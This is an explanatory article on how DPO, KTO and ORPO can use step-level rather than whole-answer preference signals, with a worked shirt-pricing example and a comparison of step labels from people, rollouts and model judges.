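# Step-level preference signals in DPO, KTO and ORPO

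## How direct preference methods learn from whole answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) train a language model on judgements of its answers. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The direct methods use neither a scoring model nor reinforcement learning. They compute a loss from the judgements themselves and reduce it with ordinary gradient descent.

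In their usual form, DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from judgements of whole answers. This suits short chat replies, which have few steps to judge separately. But a solution to a hard maths problem may run to dozens of steps, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong even if every earlier step was right. Since 2024, several research groups have therefore tried to use judgements of single steps in these methods, mostly in DPO. Their changes are easier to understand once the whole-answer version is clear.

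### Probabilities, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. The product of these probabilities along an answer $y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer after the question $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

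Practitioners work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over tokens. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and −1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.22. Longer texts tend to have lower log-probabilities because every extra token adds a term that is zero or negative. The model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over what to write next, is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

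Pretraining raises the log-probability of trillions of tokens of general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then does the same on a much smaller set of questions with good answers, so that the model answers questions instead of continuing them. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write both stages in a common form and show that both give every token of every example the same weight, 1.

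The SFT loss has no term for bad answers, so training on good answers can make bad ones more likely too. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred replies in a public dataset of human preferences. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies rose together, perhaps because good and bad replies to the same question share a topic, vocabulary and format.

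A preference pair supplies the missing contrast with a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). In the original procedure, the fine-tuned model writes two answers and a person picks the better one. Strong models now do much of the picking. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most of the popular datasets contain a frontier model's ratings of other models' outputs. For maths problems, a program can compare final answers with the known solution, which yields a pair whenever one attempt is right and another is wrong.

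### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, published starts from a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

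Two answers with equal rewards have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The model also implies that preferences are transitive. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real preferences often are not, since people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that different annotators want different things. Such cycles are less of a concern when a program marks answers right or wrong.

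The next ingredient is the objective of RLHF, which rewards good answers and charges the policy for moving:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the policy writes, and the constant $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty is needed because a learned reward is accurate only near the text used to fit it. Without a penalty, the policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

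This objective has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Lambert then shows, line by line, that this quantity equals the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution $\pi^*$, minus a term that does not depend on the policy at all. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

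$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

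The difficulty is the normalising constant $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too large to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward instead of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the question and not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains only two language models. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and looking for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, gives the DPO loss:

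$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to write $y$, and negative when it is less likely. The trained policy is therefore also a reward model, exact up to a constant for each question. This constant cancels when two answers are compared, provided both continue the same text $x$. Two answers to one question always meet this condition, but meeting it takes more care once $x$ includes part of a solution.

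The exactness also holds only at the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only there, so nothing actively keeps the policy close to the reference model earlier in training. They use this to explain why DPO overfits more easily than RLHF with an explicit KL penalty.

The gradient of the loss gives a more mechanical picture:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,(g_w-g_l)\Big]$$

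Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the preferred and the rejected answer. A training step raises the first log-probability and lowers the second. A factor between 0 and 1 scales each pair's contribution, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, removing this factor could make the model degenerate.

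Those experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, none of which required a long chain of reasoning. DPO still spread quickly, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used it or a variant. It performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, and developers now mainly use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. DPO is attractive because it is simple to run and needs little compute, so step-level versions should be judged partly on whether they keep those advantages.

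KTO and ORPO each remove one of DPO's requirements. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for paired answers. It trains on single answers labelled "desirable" or "undesirable", and its loss compares each answer's implicit reward with a reference point. KTO still needs the reference model, because the implicit reward is based on the ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the answer.

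ORPO needs pairs of answers but no reference model. Hong and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, so that SFT and preference training happen in one stage. The penalty is based on the odds of the two answers under the policy alone.

### A shirt at a discount

In an invented example, a 40-dollar shirt is 25% off, and the shop then adds 10% tax. What do two shirts cost?

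Suppose the policy has correctly found the sale price of 30 dollars. The question and the steps written so far are the prefix. One possible next step adds 3 dollars of tax, which leads to 33 dollars a shirt and the correct total of 66. Another calculates the tax on the old price and adds 4 dollars, which leads to 34 dollars a shirt and a wrong total of 68. Each step is 10 tokens long.

One can see how promising each point in the solution is by sampling several completions (rollouts) from that point and counting how many reach 66.

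| Point in the solution | Correct rollouts | Log-probability of the step, reference model | Log-probability of the step, policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix: the sale price is 30 | 5 of 8 | – | – |
| Good next step: add tax of 3 | 7 of 8 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Bad next step: add tax of 4 | 1 of 8 | −2.0 | −2.4 |

A rollout can succeed after the bad step if a later line corrects the tax, and can fail after the good step because of a new mistake.

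The DPO formula applies to this pair of steps if we treat the prefix as the question and each step as an answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward of the good step is $0.1 \times (-1.1 + 1.5) = 0.04$, and that of the bad step is $0.1 \times (-2.4 + 2.0) = -0.04$. The difference is 0.08, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.08) \approx 0.654$. Before training, when the policy and reference model are identical, the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

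The improvement looks small for a fairly large change in behaviour. The policy's probability of writing the good step has risen from 0.22 to 0.33, and its probability of writing the bad step has fallen from 0.14 to 0.09. But a $\beta$ of 0.1 shrinks log-ratios tenfold before they enter the sigmoid, so the fitted chance of preferring the good step is still only 52%, and the factor in front of the gradient has barely fallen, from 0.50 to 0.48. To reach a fitted preference of 90%, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22, and they now differ by 0.8.

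### Credit assignment

DPO ordinarily compares whole solutions. Three in eight of the rollouts that continue from the correct sale price end in a wrong total, and each of these can become the rejected answer in a preference pair even though its first step is correct. One in eight of the rollouts that pass through the bad step reaches the right total, so a solution with the wrong tax can become the preferred answer.

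What training does with such a solution follows from the fact that log-probabilities add up over tokens. The implicit reward does too, as *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of models that turn questions into database queries, writes out:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

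The gradient of the DPO loss multiplies the term for every token of the rejected answer by the same coefficient. It therefore pushes down the tokens that state the price of 30 with the same coefficient as the tokens that add 4 dollars of tax.

If the preferred and rejected solutions open with exactly the same tokens, the contributions of that shared opening cancel in both the loss and the gradient. Training penalizes correct early steps in the rejected solution when the two solutions word them differently, as independently sampled solutions nearly always do after the first few words. Once the texts diverge, even identical sentences no longer cancel, because each follows a different context.

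*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, describes training on pairs of responses with identical reasoning but different formatting. The Ling team masked everything except the formatting tokens out of the DPO loss so that training would not penalize valid reasoning in rejected responses.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the general difficulty of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a single reward at the end the credit assignment problem. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) finds it throughout the training of language models, not only in DPO, and ties its severity to length. Zhang considers giving every token equal credit crude but workable for shorter texts. A solution to a grade-school problem may take 500 tokens, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from a 2025 mathematics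 competition. The problem is worse for agents that act over many turns, because one wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it.

Several papers attribute DPO's weak results in mathematics to poor credit assignment. *MDPO* (2025) reports that DPO brings only marginal gains on long chains of reasoning, and argues that rejecting an entire answer discards correct steps and adds noise. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) credits the same argument to Step-DPO, an earlier method that trains only on the first wrong step. These papers all propose finer-grained methods, so their explanation of DPO's weakness deserves some caution.

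In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that whole-solution DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model's score on MATH, a set of competition questions, from 56.9% after SFT to 57.1%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the score rose from 77.7% to 78.9%, and on two harder sets from outside the training distribution it rose by 2.3 and 0.8 points. These small gains are consistent with DPO lowering the probability of correct early steps, but they do not establish that it did, because final accuracy cannot distinguish this from other reasons DPO might have fallen short.

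There is also a serious argument on the other side. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, rederived DPO with each token, rather than each answer, as a separate action. Write $s$ for the text so far, $a$ for the next token, $s'$ for the text with that token added, and $V^*(s)$ for the best reward obtainable from $s$ onwards, KL penalty included. The optimal policy then satisfies

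$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side measures how much the token improved the expected outcome. When these terms are summed over an answer, every $V^*$ term cancels except the value at the start. That value is the same for both answers to a question, so it drops out when they are compared, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. A policy trained on whole answers can therefore, in principle, assign the right credit to every token, and the paper proves that this form can represent any per-token reward.

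As evidence that such credit emerges in practice, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards of the planted tokens stood out, while those of the other tokens hardly changed. The paper calls this a qualitative result that needs larger studies. A false salary is also easier to detect than a wrong step in a derivation, since the model can compare it directly with the post.

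The two positions are less opposed than they look. A label on a whole answer constrains only the sum of the token rewards, which can be divided among the tokens in countless ways, and only variation across many answers can distinguish between these divisions. If the policy samples its own solutions, a correct early step makes a correct final answer more likely, so the step should appear more often in preferred solutions than in rejected ones. Over enough pairs, the updates that favour it should therefore outweigh those that count against it. On this reading, the trouble with whole-answer DPO is mainly noise. The labels favour correct steps on average, but learning from them takes a great many samples, and more as solutions get longer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) states that outcome-based DPO "overlooks the credit assignment on individual steps", which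 is right about the labels but probably too strong about what a model can learn from them.

Labeling the steps themselves would remove much of that noise. Chen and colleagues try to provide such labels with Step-level Value Preference Optimization (SVPO), which uses a tree search to estimate the value of individual steps and adds both the resulting preferences and a small value model to DPO. In their limitations section, they call DPO only an example and write that "our approach is broadly applicable to various types of preference learning algorithms". They cite KTO, ORPO and noise contrastive alignment, but leave all three to future work.

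SVPO's method does not automatically extend to KTO and ORPO. SVPO compares two steps at a time and matches the gap between their estimated values to the gap between their implicit rewards. KTO takes answers one by one, so it has no second step to compare, and ORPO has no reference model from which to compute an implicit reward. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the values of single steps remain useful without a paired step or without a reference model.

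## What a step label measures and how it is obtained

In the shirt example, adding 4 dollars of tax is a mistake, and it is the first mistake in the solution. It leaves a one-in-eight chance of reaching the right total, down from five in eight before the step. Any of these facts could serve as the step's label. Papers on step-level training often call all of them "correctness", which does little harm on a problem this easy because every label marks the step as bad. On harder cases the labels disagree, and models trained on different kinds of label learn different things.

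### Four things a label can mean

A step is locally correct if it is true and follows from the steps before it, whatever happens later. *BioPRM* (2026) labels steps in laboratory protocols this way. It marks each place where a protocol goes wrong, and does not automatically label the unchanged steps after an early error as wrong.

A whole solution can be labelled with a single number, the position of its first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number from 1 to $T+1$ for a solution of $T$ steps, where $T+1$ means that there is no error. It leaves the steps after the first error unlabelled because their correctness is ambiguous. If a solution gets the price of a shirt wrong and then doubles it accurately, it is hard to say whether the doubling is a correct step. The annotators in *AutoPRM* (2024) look for the first significant error,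 meaning a step that is wrong or that puts the right answer out of reach unless someone revises it. Every step from that point on counts as incorrect, including the accurate doubling, which BioPRM's rule would label correct.

The step value $Q$ is the chance of a correct final answer after the step, if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The advantage $A$ is the change that the step makes to that chance:

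$$Q(s,a) = \Pr(\text{correct answer}\mid s,a), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the prefix, $a$ is the step, and $V(s)$ is the chance of success from the prefix alone. These chances depend on which model writes the rest of the solution.

In the shirt example, the prefix has a value of 5/8, or 0.625, so adding 3 dollars of tax has an advantage of +0.25 and adding 4 dollars has an advantage of −0.5. The table adds three more steps, assuming that restating the price leaves the chance of success unchanged and that a repair restores it to its level after the good step.

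| Step | Locally correct? | Label under the first-error rule | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add tax of 3 | Yes | Correct | 0.875 | +0.25 |
| Add tax of 4 | No | First error | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Restate that the sale price is 30 | Yes | Correct | 0.625 | 0 |
| After the wrong tax: two shirts at 34 cost 68 | Yes | None | 0 | −0.125 |
| After the wrong tax: the tax should be 3 | Yes | None | 0.875 | +0.75 |

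### Cases where the labels disagree

Restating the sale price is correct but doesn't help solve the problem, so a label for local correctness gives the step the top score even though its advantage is zero. Some annotation schemes add a middle category for such steps. In the rubric of *VersaPRM* (2025), a step that merely repeats earlier information is "OK", and a "GOOD" step must also show a reasonable direction. A step with a logical approach can still be "GOOD" if its direction turns out to be wrong. A sensible first step that leads to algebra the model cannot finish would therefore get the top label but have a negative advantage.

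The repair in the last row has the largest advantage in the table, but the first-error rule gives it no label, and AutoPRM's scheme would mark it incorrect because it follows an error. The error and the repair together have an advantage of −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25, the same as adding the right tax straight away. Advantages therefore do not penalize a detour, apart from any value it loses on the way. Whether they should depends on what the developer wants. A reader of the solution might prefer it without the detour, but a developer of a model that checks its own work would not want to discourage corrections.

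A solution can also contain a flawed step and still reach the correct answer. Suppose a step gives the correct sale price of 30 dollars but says the discount is 12 dollars when it is 10. If the later steps use only the price, the flawed step has as high a value as a correct derivation. Such solutions are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of model-written solutions, annotators found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets. Models have improved since 2024, so the current shares may be lower, but the rise with difficulty is a reason for caution with any label that depends only on the final answer.

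The value of a step also depends on the model that completes the solution from there. Suppose a stronger model always reaches 66 from the correct sale price and, because it checks its work, still reaches 66 in seven rollouts out of eight after the wrong tax. The advantage of the wrong tax is now −0.125 instead of −0.5, although the step is just as wrong. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, treat this dependence as a defect, since they hold that the correctness of reasoning should not vary with the policy. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) makes use of it, proposing the advantage as the right reward for a step but measuring it under a separate "prover" policy. It finds that even a weak prover can substantially improve a stronger model. The shirt example suggests one possible reason. A model that recovers from almost any mistake gives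 almost every step an advantage near zero, whereas a weaker one still separates good steps from bad.

These positions conflict only if both sides mean the same thing by a good step. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, sorts methods by whether their labels express value or correctness, and describes hybrids that predict both. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built a hybrid after noticing that a correctness model was better at detecting errors in early steps and a value model was better in later ones. Their model gives one score for the correctness of the steps so far and another for the chance of future success, and they ranked solutions by a weighted sum of the two. When a 7-billion-parameter model chose among sampled solutions on three maths test sets, the hybrid averaged 68.3% accuracy,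 while a correctness scorer and a value scorer each averaged 66.3%. The gain is modest, but it would be hard to explain if the two labels measured the same thing.

### Choosing a label is choosing a reward

The disagreements above would remain even if every label were perfectly accurate, because the label determines which policy is optimal. The formula for the best policy makes this concrete, with the prefix as the question and the next step as the answer:

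$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta}$$

where $r(s,a)$ is whatever label the developer uses as the reward of the step. With local correctness as the reward, adding the right tax and restating the price both earn 1. Training then leaves their relative probabilities where the reference model had them. With the value as the reward and $\beta = 0.1$, their rewards differ by 0.25, and the optimum favours adding the tax over restating the price by a further factor of $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. Both rewards make the wrong tax very unlikely, by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the right one under correctness and about 1,800 under value.

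Sibling steps share a prefix, so $V(s)$ cancels when a method compares them, and the gap between the two tax steps is 0.75 whether you use the value or the advantage. The choice matters when a method judges a step on its own. A dull step on an easy problem can have a value of 0.9 and an excellent step on a hard problem a value of 0.3, so you need the advantage to tell which one helped.

The choice also matters when a method sums rewards over a whole solution. If each correct step gets a reward of 1, extra correct steps raise a solution's total even when they are unnecessary. Summed values have the same flaw, since each restatement of the sale price would add another 0.625. Advantages telescope, so their sum is the final reward minus the starting value. From the correct sale price to the right total, they sum to 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, which is 1 − 0.625. Along the path to 68, they sum to −0.5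 − 0.125 = −0.625, which is 0 − 0.625. Padding therefore adds nothing, and complete solutions to a question rank the same as under an outcome label. The same cancellation lets whole-answer DPO assign credit to tokens in principle.

A developer who cares only about final answers has good reason to choose the advantage, because it spreads the outcome over the steps without changing the goal. Local correctness is necessary if every line of a proof must be sound, though the policy may then lose some right answers it would have reached by luck. The first-error rule matches local correctness up to the first mistake and gives no reward after that. This avoids the ambiguous cases, but the policy learns nothing about repairing mistakes.

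### Human labels

The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023. It contains about 800,000 labels, each marking a step in a model-written solution to a MATH problem as good, neutral or bad. They collected the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

Such labels measure local correctness more directly than any rollout can, but people who can follow competition mathematics are scarce and expensive. Annotators can save time by stopping at the first incorrect step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, cite Lightman and colleagues for the view that labels up to that step are enough to train a process reward model. Annotators may also be able to drop the third class, since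 Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found little difference between training on two classes and on three.

For some kinds of reasoning, a program can replace the annotator. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) splits logical solutions into independent steps and tests each with Z3, an automatic logic checker. For grade-school maths problems, a language model first translates the problem into a statement for the proof assistant Isabelle. A formal checker's result is correct for the statement it receives, but the translation may misstate the original problem.

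### Labels from rollouts

Math-Shepherd does away with annotators by defining the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. As in the shirt example, a "completer" model writes $N$ rollouts from each step, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation. Two labels can come out of it:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of correct rollouts}}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any rollout is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

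The soft label estimates the step's value. The hard label is meant to convert that value into correctness, assuming that a mistake makes the right answer unreachable. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. If those solutions averaged six steps, the labels would have required about 21 million rollouts.

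The labels were good enough to be useful for reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, Mistral-7B scored 77.9% on GSM8K and 28.6% on MATH. Training it with rewards from a scorer of whole solutions raised its scores to 81.8% and 31.3%. Rewarding it after every step instead, using a scorer trained on the hard labels, raised them to 84.1% and 33.0%.

Luo and colleagues reduced the number of rollouts needed with OmegaPRM. Labelling every step of an $M$-step solution with $k$ rollouts per step takes $kM$ rollouts. OmegaPRM instead takes a solution with a wrong answer and searches for the first error by repeated halving. It samples rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, the method assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second half; if all fail, it searches the first. The number of rollouts grows with $k\log M$. For a solution of 16 steps and eight rollouts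 per position, that means 32 rollouts instead of 128.

The search also keeps its rollouts. Each becomes a branch of a tree, and later searches can start from any branch with a mixed record of success and failure. To choose the next one, OmegaPRM scores a rollout $r$ from a prefix $s$ by

$$\alpha^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)}\,\lambda^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

where $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ is the share of successful rollouts from the prefix, $L$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ lie between 0 and 1. A further bonus favours prefixes with few visits. Among rollouts with wrong answers, the score is highest for short ones that start from a prefix where success is likely, since these contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. The team collected 1.5 million step labels in this way. A scorer trained on them, combined with a weighted vote among sampled answers, raised Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4%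 on a 500-problem subset of MATH, although voting helps by itself and the comparison does not isolate the labels.

The tree is also useful for preference training because it often contains several different next steps after the same prefix, each with its own estimated value. A step-level version of DPO needs sibling steps like these. SVPO obtains its pairs from a tree search for the same reason.

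The halving search relies on the strong assumption, stated by Luo and colleagues, that rollouts produce no false positives or negatives. The shirt problem violates this assumption when a three-step solution finds the sale price, adds an incorrect 4 dollars of tax, and doubles 34 to get 68. One rollout in eight succeeds after the wrong tax, so the search treats everything up to that point as sound and marks the last step as the error, even though its multiplication is accurate. Math-Shepherd's hard label also marks the wrong tax as good.

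### How far to trust eight rollouts

Estimated values also vary by chance. If the true success rate is $p$, an estimate from $n$ independent rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This error is largest when $p$ is one half, at 0.25 for four rollouts and 0.18 for eight. The following standard errors for the shirt example assume that the measured rates are the true ones.

| Quantity | True value | Standard error, 4 rollouts each | Standard error, 8 rollouts each |
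|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prefix | 0.625 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Value of the good step | 0.875 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Value of the bad step | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Advantage of the good step | +0.25 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Advantage of the bad step | −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Gap between the two steps | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The advantage of the good step is barely larger than its standard error. If one sampled all the rollouts again, the good step would appear no better than the prefix about 18% of the time with eight rollouts and 33% with four. The ranking of the two sibling steps is much more reliable. The good step would fail to score higher than the bad one less than 0.1% of the time with eight rollouts and about 1.1% with four.

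A small number of rollouts can reliably order two sibling steps only when their true values are far apart. Steps with true values of 0.5 and 0.6 differ by 0.1, but with eight rollouts each, the standard error of the difference is 0.25, so their estimated order is little better than a guess. Reducing the standard error of a single value near 0.5 to 0.05 takes about 100 rollouts. Step pairs with large gaps are therefore much more useful than pairs with small ones, unless more rollouts are sampled.

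Hard labels have a different problem, which is that more sampling makes a wrong step more likely to get a positive label. If the completer has a one-in-eight chance of recovering from a wrong step, the step gets a positive label 41% of the time with four rollouts, 66% with eight and 88% with sixteen. On hard problems, correct steps can also get negative labels. If the completer succeeds only once in twenty attempts after a correct step, eight rollouts will all fail 66% of the time. *SCAN* (2025) likewise attributes most of the noise in Monte Carlo labels to the limitations of the completer.

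Xie and colleagues try to correct the overestimates directly. They use a language model to detect where a solution reflects on or corrects a step, and reduce that step's inflated reward accordingly. While training the scorer, they also let it revise noisy labels in proportion to its confidence.

### Judges, rollouts and people compared

The alternative requiring the least compute is to have a language model read the solution and judge each step. This takes one pass over the text instead of eight completions per step, and it doesn't need a known answer. Step-KTO, a step-level variant of KTO, gets its step labels this way.

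The most informative comparison of the three sources is *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from rollouts, from a 72-billion-parameter judge and from people. They used each resulting scorer to pick the best of eight sampled solutions, and also tested it on ProcessBench, where a scorer has to find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

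| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench, average F1 | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH only | Accuracy when picking the best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Judge (same solutions as the row above) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

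Training on human labels produced the best error finder with the least data. This held on olympiad problems, even though the annotators had labeled only MATH problems. Scorers trained on rollout labels did best on grade-school problems and much worse on hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the scorer trained on the team's own rollouts accepted only 54% of the fully correct solutions, which would be expected if many correct steps had been labeled negative because the completer could not finish the problem.

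Some of the gap comes from a mismatch between the labels and the test. ProcessBench measures whether a scorer can locate the first error, and rollouts measure value, so a perfect value model would still lose points whenever a flawed step doesn't lower the chance of a correct final answer. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction and argue that a process reward model should judge the current step, while value models should predict future success. Their results are strong evidence against substituting rollouts for correctness labels, but weaker evidence against using rollouts to estimate values, as several step-level preference methods do.

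The last column almost reverses the ranking, and all four scorers did slightly worse than a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The team attributes the reversal to solutions that reach a correct answer through flawed steps. A scorer that tolerates such solutions looks good when only the final answer counts. The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of the ProcessBench solutions of this type, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

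The team combined the two noisy sources by keeping only the solutions for which the rollout and judge labels put the error in the same place, about 40% of the data. On ProcessBench, a scorer trained on this subset did about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full dataset, and far better than one trained on all the rollout labels. The team's released 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way, scored 73.5.

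They also varied how to convert rollout counts into labels. Calling a step wrong only when all eight rollouts failed gave the best scorers, and every stricter threshold made them worse. This is surprising because the rule often accepts errors like the wrong tax. Perhaps labelling correct steps wrong on hard problems harms a scorer more than labelling some wrong steps correct on easy ones. Hard and soft labels performed about equally on the unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better after filtering. The team wanted a scorer of correctness, so that result does not carry over to a method that uses the value itself.

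Judges have also become much better since that comparison. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists ProcessBench scores of 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude 4.7 Opus, both using only a prompt. Even Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, scores 63.8 without further training, above the larger scorer trained on human labels. When Fan and colleagues trained the same model on rollout labels with SCAN, a method designed to remove noise from them, its score fell to 61.7. For correctness labels in mathematics, there now seems little reason to use rollouts.

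The case for judges is less clear where a good step is harder to define. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports 84% overall agreement with human annotators in an audit of a judge's labels for search-based question answering.

### Step labels without step annotation

In 2026 two research groups went further and trained step scorers without step labels from any source. Gadetsky and colleagues also dispense with known final answers. Their method starts from the probabilities that a language model already assigns to verdicts. It inserts a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the supposed error itself, then adds up the log-probabilities of those signs:

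$$\mathcal{S}(j) = \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+} + \log p_j^{-}$$

If we assume there is no error, every step gets a plus and the last term disappears. The position with the highest score is the model's prediction. On its own, this is just an unusual way to prompt a judge. The improvement comes from scoring many solutions in one long text, so that the proposed verdicts on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a scorer to propose sets of positions that are plausible together. The joint score can become very high when every solution in a batch has the same error position, so the team had to add a correction against this degenerate solution.

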